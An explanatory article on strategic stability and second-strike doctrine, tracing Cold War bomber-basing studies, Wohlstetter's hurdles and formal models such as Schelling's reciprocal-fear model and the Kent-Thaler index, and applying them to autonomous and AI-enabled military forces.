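# Fragile stability and second-strike doctrine applied to autonomous military systems

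## What do stability, first strike and second strike mean?

Strategic stability means that rivals have no pressing reason to start or escalate a major war that neither wants. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s for nuclear weapons. They concluded that deterrence is safe only when each side can absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to AI-enabled forces, which depend on artificial intelligence (AI) for sensing, targeting, coordination or command.

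The reasoning starts with two rivals who both prefer peace, but each fears that the other will strike first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling pictured a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. Either may still shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to only for the same reason. Schelling wrote that self-defence between nuclear powers becomes complicated once a country must fear that its rival will attack only to prevent an attack that would itself be meant "to keep him from striking us". In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he had already asked whether such fears could reinforce each other between two perfectly rational players, a question that calls for a formal model.

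Two sides can be evenly armed and still be in danger. Schelling observed that the revolver of the Old West let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so it rewarded the quicker draw. If both men could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing early. He concluded that a balance of nuclear forces is stable only when neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back. A country that knows it could still strike back can also risk waiting when its radar shows something odd.

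### First-strike, crisis and arms-race stability

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable an opponent's forces before the opponent can use them. The first-strike incentive is the advantage a decision-maker sees in striking first rather than being struck first. Because the incentive depends on perception, a government that wrongly believes its missiles are exposed feels the same pressure as one whose missiles really are.

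First-strike stability means that the forces themselves give neither side much of this incentive. It depends on factors such as the hardness of missile silos, the accuracy of missiles and the performance of interceptors. Crisis stability is broader. It is the degree to which a crisis can run its course without pressure, accident or haste driving either side into war. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, James Acton (2013) regards first-strike stability as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because leaders also act on emotion, bad advice and garbled messages. Usage varies, and Pollack (2017), of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, treats the two terms as synonyms. The distinction is important for automated forces because even if both sides' weapons would all survive an attack, one side's software may still misread a radar track and open fire.

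Acton thinks a state that fears nuclear attack in a crisis is more likely to use a few weapons, hoping to frighten its opponent into backing down, than to attempt a disarming first strike. He added that only Russia had anything near the capacity to carry out such a strike against the United States.

Arms-race stability exists when no state has reason to enlarge or improve its forces out of fear that an opponent would gain by striking first in a future crisis. Acton argues that this is the same phenomenon as crisis stability over a longer timescale. A state that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes or put them on alert within hours or days. In August 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them. A state can also move existing weapons over months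 or build new ones over years. Acton counts the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba as partly a case of moving weapons for this reason, since Nikita Khrushchev had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Every nuclear-armed state has road-mobile missiles or missile submarines, even though choosing them generally means giving up some accuracy and payload, most likely because they are harder to hit.

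What "strategic stability" adds to these terms is a matter of dispute. Acton reports three usages that Edward Warner, an American arms-control negotiator, had distinguished:

- the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force
- the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states
- a world in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations

*Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, adopts the narrowest of these definitions and notes how closely it follows a joint Soviet-American statement of 1990. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, gives both a narrow sense, the absence of any incentive for a disarming nuclear first strike, and a broader one, the absence of military conflict between nuclear powers. Governments use the term more loosely. Russian officials have stretched it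 to cover imbalances in conventional armies, and much Chinese writing holds that it presupposes a symmetry of power that China and the United States lack. In Acton's view, this looseness leads people to argue about missile defence at cross purposes.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) uses a definition in which stability exists when two or more countries perceive a stable balance of capabilities and intentions, so that none of them needs to start or escalate a war, though any of them could still deliberately choose to. This fits a war that begins between two fleets of uncrewed ships better than a purely nuclear definition, which would leave it out.

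Some strategists have rejected the whole idea. Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter complained in 1988 that it assumes countries attack mainly because they misread each other, when the real causes of war are political. Acton agrees that the causes are political and denies that anyone claimed otherwise. He argues that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is better if neither side feels it must fire first. That seems right, but it means that first-strike incentives can explain how a crisis becomes a war and don't explain much about why the crisis arose.

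First-mover advantage is easy to confuse with the offence-defence balance. A first-mover advantage exists when the side that fires first ends up better off, while the offence-defence balance describes whether taking territory is easier than holding it. Machine guns in the First World War made territory very hard to take. Anti-ship missiles give an advantage to the fleet that fires first, because the ships it sinks cannot launch their remaining missiles, but no territory need change hands. A new weapon may change one without changing the other, so the claim that drones "favour the attacker" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether they reward firing first or make territory easier to take.

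### Fragile stability

A ball at the bottom of a bowl is in a stable equilibrium because it rolls back after a nudge. A pencil balanced on its tip is also in equilibrium, but a slight push topples it. Both stay still when undisturbed, so decades of peace between nuclear powers are weak evidence of stability. Stability depends on what would happen after a shock, such as a false alarm or a new weapon that exposes forces their owner had thought safe. Most real rivalries are probably like a ball in a shallow dish, which stays in the dish after small knocks, and the practical problem is to judge how large a knock would push it out.

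Fragile stability is peace that holds while undisturbed but can be overturned by a small shock. The phrase is descriptive and appears to have no settled technical use in the literature on deterrence. The United States Institute of Peace's *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* (2025) uses similar wording in passing, referring to a deteriorating "fragile nuclear peace". The closest older word is "delicate", which Albert Wohlstetter, in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), applied to a deterrent that many of his contemporaries took to be automatic. The word caught on, and Francis Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes a recollection from those years that "we did not want deterrence to be too 'delicate'". In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 magazine article, Schelling asked for forces that need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory when the lights start flashing".

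### Second strike, counterforce and two surprising weapons

An assured second-strike capability is the ability to absorb the worst plausible attack and still inflict damage that the attacker finds unacceptable. When both sides have this capability, and both know that they do, the situation is called mutually assured destruction. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*, this had become the "gold standard" of stability by 1969, when Washington and Moscow opened talks on limiting their nuclear forces, though some policy-makers on each side disagreed.

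Second-strike capability depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, so a peacetime count can be badly misleading. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with only a 10 per cent chance of survival.

Counterforce is attack on an opponent's weapons and command system rather than on its cities. A first strike would have to succeed through counterforce, and the hardest part is finding the targets. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, explain that second-strike forces survive today largely because an attacker struggles to find a mobile missile or a submarine and then track it until a weapon arrives. Better sensing might therefore help an attacker much more than a bigger warhead, which is of little use to an attacker who does not know where to aim it.

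Schelling sorted weapons by what their owner loses by waiting. A weapon at one extreme is so well hidden or protected that it works as well after an enemy attack as before. A weapon at the other extreme could not survive an attack, or is so specialised in destroying enemy launchers that it is of little use once those launchers have fired. Its owner has a reason to strike first, and the enemy, seeing this, does too. Most weapons fall between these extremes, and Schelling warned that banning everything with any first-strike value might leave too little for retaliation.

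On Schelling's reasoning, missile submarines are reassuring when both sides have them, even though each carries enough warheads to ruin a country. A submarine that the enemy cannot find can still fire after an attack, so its captain does not need to fire first and can wait out a false alarm. The enemy also gains nothing by destroying airfields and silos if the submarines will retaliate anyway. Schelling suggested that the United States should perhaps not even want to be the only country with such submarines, because a rival that feels safe has less reason to strike first. He accepted that navies must keep looking for ways to detect submarines, but hoped they would fail.

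A missile shield has the opposite effect, although it harms nobody directly. Suppose a country owns 500 missiles and its rival builds a shield that can stop 30. Against all 500, the shield is close to useless. But if the rival first destroys 470 of them on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 30, and an attack that would have been suicidal starts to look survivable. Acton notes that potential adversaries of the United States fear it could hit their launchers with precise conventional weapons and then intercept the missiles that remain. Acton adds that this fear could create pressure in a crisis whether or not it is technically justified.

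The effect of a missile defence on stability also depends on what it protects. Schelling found a defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from one large bomb discouraging, but thought that one guaranteed to save a good part of the bomber and missile force might be all that deterrence required. Interceptors around a missile field preserve the owner's second strike, while interceptors covering the whole country may take away the opponent's.

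### What autonomy changes, and what it leaves alone

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human decision. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has picked, as when a homing missile steers itself towards an aircraft that a pilot has chosen. A supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon picks its own targets while nobody is able to intervene, at least for a time. These levels describe only how targets are chosen, so a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is still semi-autonomous if an operator decides what it hits.

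Autonomy does not require recent AI either. Horowitz and colleagues point out that militaries have for decades used systems that follow if-then rules written by people, including in nuclear operations. These systems are dependable in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones. Machine learning systems, which derive their behaviour from patterns in data, handle messier inputs, but an enemy may feed them deceptive images or corrupt their training data.

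Arguments about "AI weapons" often conflate several changes. Robotics removes the crew from the vehicle, which allows longer patrols and makes losses easier to bear. It also makes swarms possible. A swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another without an operator steering each one, though a person may still choose the targets. Autonomous targeting removes the human decision from the individual attack. A force that can fight without radio links helps stability by giving an enemy less reason to open a war by cutting those links, but it may also be impossible to recall, which hurts stability. To separate the effects of autonomous targeting from those of the vehicle, one should compare an autonomous weapon with a semi-autonomous one of the same range and payload.

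AI in sensing requires no new weapons. The World Economic Forum (2018) described a system that combines drone feeds, satellite data and social media posts into a full picture of an adversary's weapons and defences, and warned that autonomous systems can make catastrophic war more likely without killing anyone. The missiles that exploit such a picture might be decades old, with humans controlling every launch. AI in command can sort reports and give leaders more time to think, or it can speed up events and encourage them to defer to the machine, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.

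As of 2026, these categories differ sharply in how widely they are used. Uncrewed vehicles are in wide use. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin (2026) describe Ukraine's rapid innovation with air and sea drones, including heavy drones for long-range strike. However, who picks the target is not part of the definition of "drone", and an outside observer can rarely tell from the hardware. Navies have used supervised autonomy for decades in ship defences such as the American Aegis system, whose operators are aboard the ship it protects.

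Horowitz writes that nuclear forces have used automation since the 1960s, but that the algorithms in the well-known historical cases did not use machine learning, and that it is too early to judge from evidence how integrating AI will affect the nuclear domain. He describes AI that could track mobile launchers or submarines in near real time as a possibility that research programmes are still pursuing. Uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles are even more doubtful. Observers disagree about whether Russia's Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, exists as a working system, and the United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber.

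## How did the Cold War make retaliation survive a surprise attack?

In the early 1950s the United States relied on bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons, and most of these bombers stood in the open on airfields. In the summer of 1951 RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, took up a question from the Air Staff about where those airfields should be. The answer came to depend on how many bombers would survive an enemy attack on their bases.

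### The study of bomber bases

In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) examined the force the Air Force planned for 1956 to 1961. Its core was about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, which could strike a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. The Soviet industrial heartland lay 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the bases in the United States. The Air Force therefore meant to keep most of the bombers on 30 bases at home in peacetime and fly them to about 70 bases overseas once war began.

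The study compared four ways of operating the bombers in wartime:

- from advanced overseas bases, close to the Soviet Union
- from intermediate overseas bases, further back
- from the United States, with refuelling in the air
- from the United States, with short stops for fuel at overseas airfields

Bases near the Soviet Union saved fuel and gave bombers a choice of routes past the air defences, but Soviet aircraft could easily reach them. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a single mass strike on the American home bases with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers if the bases lacked adequate warning. With adequate warning, crews could fly the aircraft away and losses would fall below 20 per cent. Many home bases were too close to the edge of the radar network to count on that warning.

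The overseas bases were more vulnerable. Five-sixths of them lay within 100 miles of the sea, warning times were very short, and evacuating most of them did not look feasible. A small number of atomic bombs could eliminate most of the bombers that had survived the attack on the United States and moved abroad.

Refuelling in the air would keep the bombers out of reach, but tankers were expensive. A campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets would cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling. Intermediate bases did worst, since they combined the cost of long flights with most of the danger of overseas bases. The study favoured keeping the bombers at home and using overseas airfields only for refuelling. A bomber would spend two or three hours on an airfield near enemy territory, and feints and dummy aircraft would make it hard for an attacker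 to guess when a real bomber was there.

Wohlstetter and colleagues admitted that they did not reliably know what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956, so they looked for a system that would work even if their guesses were wrong. An enemy can use more bombs against extra bases and bigger bombs against stronger shelters. When the study assumed that the Soviet Union would commit 30 bombs, the advanced overseas bases ranked in the middle. At 120 bombs, they cost as much as the air-refuelled system. The increase affected the favoured system much less because it relied on keeping the bombers away from where the bombs fell.

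The study also switched from measuring the cost of each bomber bought to measuring the cost of each bomber that survived to fight. Better defences for the overseas bases would raise the first cost by 30 per cent but lower the second by 35 per cent.

One recommendation was to automate the order to evacuate the bombers. A running statistical analysis of unidentified aircraft on the radar network would trigger the order, at a threshold low enough to send the bombers away perhaps two or three times a year. The study separated this order from the plan for deploying bombers to attack, so a false alarm would waste fuel and flying hours but would not send bombers to attack. That made it reasonable to automate the evacuation order.

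The Air Force recalled many bombers to the United States and came to use its overseas bases chiefly for refuelling. This solution did not last long, however. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with essentially no warning.

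### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

By 1958 many Western writers believed that nuclear weapons on both sides had made a major war almost impossible. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. In the 1958 RAND version of *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter replied that this assumed the ten bombs would arrive. He put the chance that any one of the bombers would survive such an attack at about one in a million, even if they stood at ten separate places in extremely strong shelters.

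He then listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear:

1. **Peacetime operation.** The force must run steadily for years on a feasible budget, without intolerable accidents or false alarms. Convoys of missiles on European roads might be hard to destroy, but they would alarm the governments whose roads they used.
2. **Survival.** Enough of the force must outlast the enemy's attack. Bombers on alert deep inside a warning network looked safe against other bombers and very unsafe against missiles fired from the sea.
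3. **Command.** Someone must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order to the weapons. Submarines and airborne bombers were weak here because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres.
4. **Reach.** The weapons must get to enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission. Most American bombers of the early 1960s would need tankers, overseas landing places or both.
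5. **Penetration.** The weapons must get past fighters and defensive missiles. Small missiles such as the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris could carry fewer decoys.
6. **Destruction of the target.** The weapons must do their damage in spite of shelters, dispersal and evacuation. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. Strong blast shelters would raise the number needed to about 60, and deep rock shelters might raise it above a thousand.

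A force must clear all six hurdles, so moderate losses at each combine into a severe loss overall. If, for illustration, a weapon had an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, and these chances were independent, only about 33 per cent of the weapons would do their job. This calculation does not fit command, because a failure there can stop every weapon at once, including those the attack left undamaged. The hurdles must also be funded from the same budget. Wohlstetter pointed out that an expensive way of surviving leaves fewer weapons to get through the enemy's defences, where numbers matter most.

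### What each remedy protected against

*Alert* protected aircraft against an attack that gave some warning. Bombers already in the air did not need warning, but keeping them there was very expensive. According to the public record for 1956, each American bomber flew an average of 31 hours a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Yet Wohlstetter reported a widespread belief that a third of the bombers were airborne and ready at all times.

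*Dispersal* forced an attacker to send a larger raid, which was easier to detect and harder to coordinate. But as a main defence, it left the defender at a cost disadvantage. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and one missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars could destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour.

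Both measures also raised the risk of an accidental war. To reduce it, the Air Force used a "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers that took off on an uncertain warning turned back unless they received a definite order to continue. If bombers had instead continued unless recalled, one broken radio during a false alarm could have led a single aircraft to start a war. Missiles could not be turned back after launch, so Wohlstetter expected leaders to want much clearer evidence before firing them. This made it more important that the missiles could survive an attack while leaders waited.

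*Hardened silos*, underground launchers heavily protected against blast, meant that missiles did not have to launch before an attack arrived. To destroy the missiles, an attacker had to land at least one warhead very close to each silo. The protection depended on the attacker's missiles being inaccurate.

The United States placed Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe to answer the Soviet rockets, without ensuring that they could survive a surprise attack. They used liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep in the missile for long, and press reports suggested that they would have no blast-resistant shelters. Wohlstetter thought they would contribute little to retaliation because they were exposed. But missiles near the enemy could do a great deal of damage if launched first, so he warned that such a force might provoke the attack it was supposed to deter.

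Submarines stayed hidden, which protected them from accurate missiles. But hiding made them harder to command, and their early missiles were too inaccurate to threaten much besides cities and other soft targets.

Spreading nuclear weapons across bombers, land-based missiles and submarines protected against a breakthrough that threatened any one of them. An attacker with sonar good enough to find the submarines would still face the missiles in their silos, and more accurate weapons that could destroy the silos would not help it find the submarines. The mix also made an attack hard to time. Missiles from submarines near the coast could reach bomber bases within minutes, while intercontinental missiles took about half an hour to reach the silos. If the attacker launched both at once, the explosions at the airfields would warn the missile crews. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that both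 landed together, the bombers would have time to take off. Rodriguez (2019), in *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike*, credits the long survival of both arsenals to a combination of concealment and armour.

*Surviving command posts* protected against an attack on the leadership. From 1961 to 1990 the American bomber command kept an aircraft called Looking Glass in the air around the clock, with a general on board who could take over if the ground headquarters was destroyed. Navy aircraft trailing long wire antennas could relay orders to submarines. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for passing on launch orders if its leaders were killed.

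The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped retaliation clear the fifth hurdle by banning nationwide defences that might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. It allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. The United States withdrew in 2002, ending the treaty.

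### How secure was retaliation in practice?

The search for ways around these remedies and the treaty continued. According to Trinkunas and Lin, the historian Francis Gavin holds that the United States never truly accepted that an adversary's nuclear weapons should deter it, and that its war plans reflected the ambition to make a nuclear war winnable. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green reconstruct the intelligence work behind that ambition and argue that American efforts to find Soviet weapons succeeded far better than most experts believed.

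In their account, most RAND strategists in the 1950s wrongly assumed that the secretive Soviet Union had hidden its air bases well. But Project Wringer had already questioned more than 300,000 prisoners of war, scientists and others returning from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and had produced detailed maps of military sites. Spy planes and, from 1960, Corona satellites supplied the remaining detail. The RAND analyst Andrew Marshall, who knew some of this, wrote in 1960 that Soviet bombers had no ground alert and took six to eight hours to load, which made them "sitting ducks". RAND had worked out in detail how American bombers might be destroyed on the ground, but Soviet bombers were in at least as much danger.

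The US Navy tracked early Soviet missile submarines, even though submarines were supposed to be harder to find than other nuclear forces. It laid hydrophones on the seabed to use a layer of the ocean in which sound travels hundreds of miles with little loss. The Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to come within range of the United States. The hydrophones gave a rough position, and an American attack submarine then followed the Soviet one, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the submarines they were trailing.

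The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s with Delta-class submarines. Their longer-range missiles could reach the United States from waters near home, where the Soviet navy could protect the submarines. The US Navy answered with ships towing sensitive sonar, sensors it could place quickly, and reportedly taps on undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled feeling "very comfortable" that the navy could do something serious to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

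The evidence on mobile land missiles is thinner. The Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 in 1985, and in July of that year President Reagan's administration ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile missiles. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. One method was to intercept radio messages between the launchers, their support vehicles and headquarters. Another was a stealthy drone that would watch the launchers continuously, but the Cold War ended before the Air Force could field it, and the programme was cancelled.

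Long and Green infer much of the programme's success from hints, because censors removed the relevant pages of the official history. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised their research but expected critics to object to how often they wrote "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". The submarine evidence is stronger because it includes collisions, named officers and changes in Soviet behaviour. Even if the programme had fully met the agency's own standard for success against the mobile missiles, a quarter to half of them might have remained.

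Sceptics often cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green think this is a poor guide. The United States had not mapped the launch sites beforehand, the Iraqis sent orders by cable and courier, and a nuclear warhead needs a much less exact location than a conventional bomb. A nuclear power could also keep its launchers off the radio, which partly supports the sceptics. Long and Green answer that crews without radio would wait longer for orders, unless their government had authorised them in advance to fire.

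Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked in any particular year, but they acknowledge that Soviet forces became much harder to destroy during the 1960s. The Soviet Union built more missiles, hardened its silos and shortened its response time from several hours to minutes in a crisis.

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that computers have undermined both hardening and concealment by improving accuracy and remote sensing. If half the warheads aimed at a silo land close enough to destroy it, halving the typical miss distance raises that share to about 94 per cent, according to the usual formula for how shots scatter around a target. Lieber and Press conclude that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and they recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Their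 argument about technology does not require that recommendation, and a country that sees its rival following it has more reason to disperse its weapons, build more of them or delegate launch authority.

The usual reply is that an attacker needs near-perfect success and could never be sure of it. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter in a volume from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an "optimistic" school that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly. Leitenberg (2026), in a text that appears to date from the Cold War, argued that both superpowers had so many weapons that each could still destroy the other's economy after any plausible losses. Even if an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of sinking each of 20 submarines, and the chances were independent, its chance of sinking all 20 would be only about 36 per cent,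 and a single surviving submarine might carry a dozen or more missiles.

The weakness in that calculation is its assumption that each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others'. An attacker who has broken the fleet's codes may be able to find every submarine, and the owner may not know. Wohlstetter also objected that the defender should not assume both sides are equally uncertain, because the attacker chooses the moment and can watch the defender's weaknesses at every hurdle. He recalled that a British air chief marshal had found "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan" on 3 December 1941, days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Malaya. Even an uncertain leader who thinks that war is coming anyway may see danger in waiting and accept a gamble that would seem mad in calmer times.

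The reply seems stronger than the objections for the superpowers of the 1970s and 1980s, because their thousands of warheads left a wide margin for error. It is much less reassuring for a country with a few dozen weapons. Beliefs about the margin also affected policy well before the arsenals peaked. Long and Green report that when President Kennedy ordered officials to draft a first-strike plan, he relied on satellite photographs showing that the Soviet Union had no working missile force.

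### What the remedies needed

Bombers needed warning to escape a surprise attack, and governments needed years to replace one way of protecting their forces with the next. The first Polaris patrol, in 1960, came nine years after the RAND study began. Large forces change slowly, so each side usually had some years to see a new threat coming and respond.

Making retaliation survive a surprise attack also took a great deal of money, often more than forecast. Wohlstetter noted that the estimated cost of one missile rose from about 35,000 dollars in 1949 to about 2 million in 1957. He doubted that smaller allies could afford a secure force of their own. They also lacked the protection of distance, because they were in the same regions as the most exposed American bases.

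Geography also made it easier for the United States to hide its submarines than for the Soviet Union. The United States had long coastlines on open oceans, while Soviet submarines heading for the Atlantic had to pass through waters full of American listening devices. Soviet submarines became harder to find once longer-range missiles removed the need for that journey.

Finally, each side needed some view of the other's forces. Corona satellite photographs ended American fears of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, though they also helped identify targets. The 1972 treaty relied on satellites for verification, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's. Wohlstetter had pointed out that a photograph cannot show what the crew of a missile base intends to do. It can show how many silos, large radars and submarines a country has. Submarines are easy to count in port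 but much harder to find at sea.

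## How can the incentive to strike first be measured?

Suppose a government thinks its rival may attack and must either strike now or wait. Striking first costs it a, being struck first costs it b, and peace costs nothing. If p is the chance that the rival attacks while the government waits, waiting costs p × b on average. Striking looks cheaper once a is less than p × b, which means once

p > a/b

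Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival struck first (b = 100). If the rival's weapons stand in the open, a surprise attack might destroy most of them and reduce the government's loss from striking first to 20. The threshold is then 20/100, or 0.2. A government that put the chance of attack at one in four would expect to lose 25 by waiting and 20 by striking, so it would strike, even though it would much rather have peace. If the rival instead protects its weapons well enough to hit back almost as hard as if it had attacked first, the loss from striking first rises to 95 and the threshold to 0.95. At the same one-in-four chance of attack, the government would still expect to lose only 25 by waiting, so it would wait.

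Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". He also considered how far the value of waiting exceeds the value of striking. The wider this gap, the more a leader can misjudge and still hold back, and the more effort the leader will put into preventing accidents and unauthorised launches.

Ellsberg allowed for losses even in peace, since a government may be losing a limited war, its allies or its hold on its own population. If those losses equal c, the threshold becomes (a − c)/(b − c). When c is 10, the threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.11 in the exposed case, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 in the protected case. Secure retaliation therefore also keeps the incentive to strike first low when a government's political situation worsens.

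Ellsberg's test case was placing unprotected American missiles in Europe, which Wohlstetter had warned might provoke an attack. Because the missiles were exposed, they made striking first only slightly worse for the Soviet Union. But they made being struck first much worse, which lowered the Soviet threshold for striking. They also made an American first strike more effective, which lowered the American threshold and gave Soviet leaders more reason to fear one. An analyst who considered only whether the missiles made attacking worse for the Soviet Union would have approved of them.

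### Schelling's model of reciprocal fear

The calculation so far treats p as fixed, but the chance that the rival attacks depends partly on the rival's own fear of being attacked. Schelling modelled that feedback in his 1958 paper.

He valued peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at h, being the victim of one at −h, and a simultaneous attack at 0. He also gave each side some chance, P, of attacking when it should not, because of irrationality, a mistake or an accident, and assumed that both sides know both chances. A side then does better by holding back as long as its rival's P is below 1 − h.

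With h at 0.5, the limit is 0.5. If each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally, a policy of restraint is worth 0.64 to each and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If the chance is 0.8, restraint is worth only 0.04 and attacking a side that means to hold back is worth 0.1, so both attack and end up with 0, slightly less than if both had held back.

Fear does not build up by degrees in this model, although Schelling had expected it to. Neither side attacks by choice, and the danger stays at the original 0.2, unless one side's P passes the limit, in which case both attack at once. The chain of "he thinks that I think" adds nothing, because if the basic risk is too small to make either side shoot, neither has to fear that the other will shoot out of fear.

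A spiral does appear once each side relies on an imperfect warning system. Radar operators may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or the reverse. For a given budget, a government can miss fewer attacks only by accepting more false alarms. When it becomes more afraid, it demands less evidence before firing. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then lowers its standard of evidence too.

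Whether the spiral stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side starts with a 4 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. The chances rise to 6 per cent, then 7, then 7.5, and settle at 8. If each side adds nine-tenths of a point instead, they settle at 40 per cent. If each adds a full point or more, they keep rising until war is certain. In general, the spiral stops when the two sides' reaction rates multiply to less than 1, so a government that reacts weakly can partly make up for one that reacts strongly.

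Even if the spiral stops, both sides end up worse off than if both had demanded more evidence. In the symmetrical version of the model, if both sides must have identical systems and winning by surprise is worth less than peace, the best agreement is to have no warning systems at all. But neither side can inspect the other's standard of evidence, which is a rule for a decision nobody has made yet. Schelling added that better warning technology does not always help, because some improvements would lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

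He also found that a side can gain by being visibly bad at surprise attacks. If h is 0.8, the limit on P is 0.2. If a surprise attack by either side would succeed only half the time, h is effectively 0.4 and the limit rises to 0.6.

### The Kent-Thaler index

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler turned this kind of reasoning into a measure for real arsenals in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They began with an exchange calculation: if one side attacks the other's nuclear forces, how many weapons does each have left? They then converted the weapons that each side could deliver into a share of the other country's people and industry destroyed. For each leader, the cost of a war has two parts:

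cost = damage to one's own country + λ × share of the enemy left undamaged

The weight λ (lambda) expresses how much the leader cares about hurting the enemy compared with sparing his own country. The index is

(cost of going first ÷ cost of going second) for one side × the same ratio for the other

Each ratio is the a/b from the simple calculation. An index near 1 means that neither side gains much by striking first, and an index near 0 means that at least one side gains a great deal.

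Suppose, with invented figures, that λ is 0.5 and that the side that strikes first destroys 90 per cent of the enemy and suffers 60 per cent damage in return. Striking first then costs 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.65, and striking second costs 0.9 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 1.1. The ratio is 0.59 and, if both sides are alike, the index is the square of that ratio, about 0.35. If better-protected forces raise the damage from retaliation to 88 per cent, the costs become 0.93 and 0.96 and the index rises to about 0.94.

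The inputs are the number of missiles, the warheads on each, their accuracy and reliability, the share of bombers and submarines on alert, and the value of λ. An analyst can count the missiles but has to guess λ. Multiplying the ratios also hides which side is exposed. Ratios of 0.95 and 0.2 give 0.19, as do two ratios of about 0.44, although the first pair describes one frightened government and the second two moderately worried ones. The index also covers only the stakes and omits p, so a low score between friendly countries need not mean that war is likely.

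*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) used this method and found no undue instability between the American and Soviet forces of the time, but warned that merely cutting both arsenals would do little for stability and might reduce it. The types of weapon and how each side based them had more effect than the totals. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) again judged stability robust and concluded that a nationwide missile defence on either side would generally weaken it. In *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, the physicist Gregory Canavan used the same ratio of costs and found that stability increases when each missile carries fewer warheads or when each warhead is less likely to destroy its target.

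### Hughes's salvo model

The index measures damage to whole countries, which makes it a poor fit for a battle between fleets. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, developed a simpler model for ships that fire missiles at each other. Older models treated combat as steady attrition. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) describes Hughes's approach, which treats a missile battle as a series of separate pulses. In words,

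ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles the defender stops) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

The middle term covers more than interceptors. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations*, an analysis from the Center for International Maritime Security, includes jamming and decoys.

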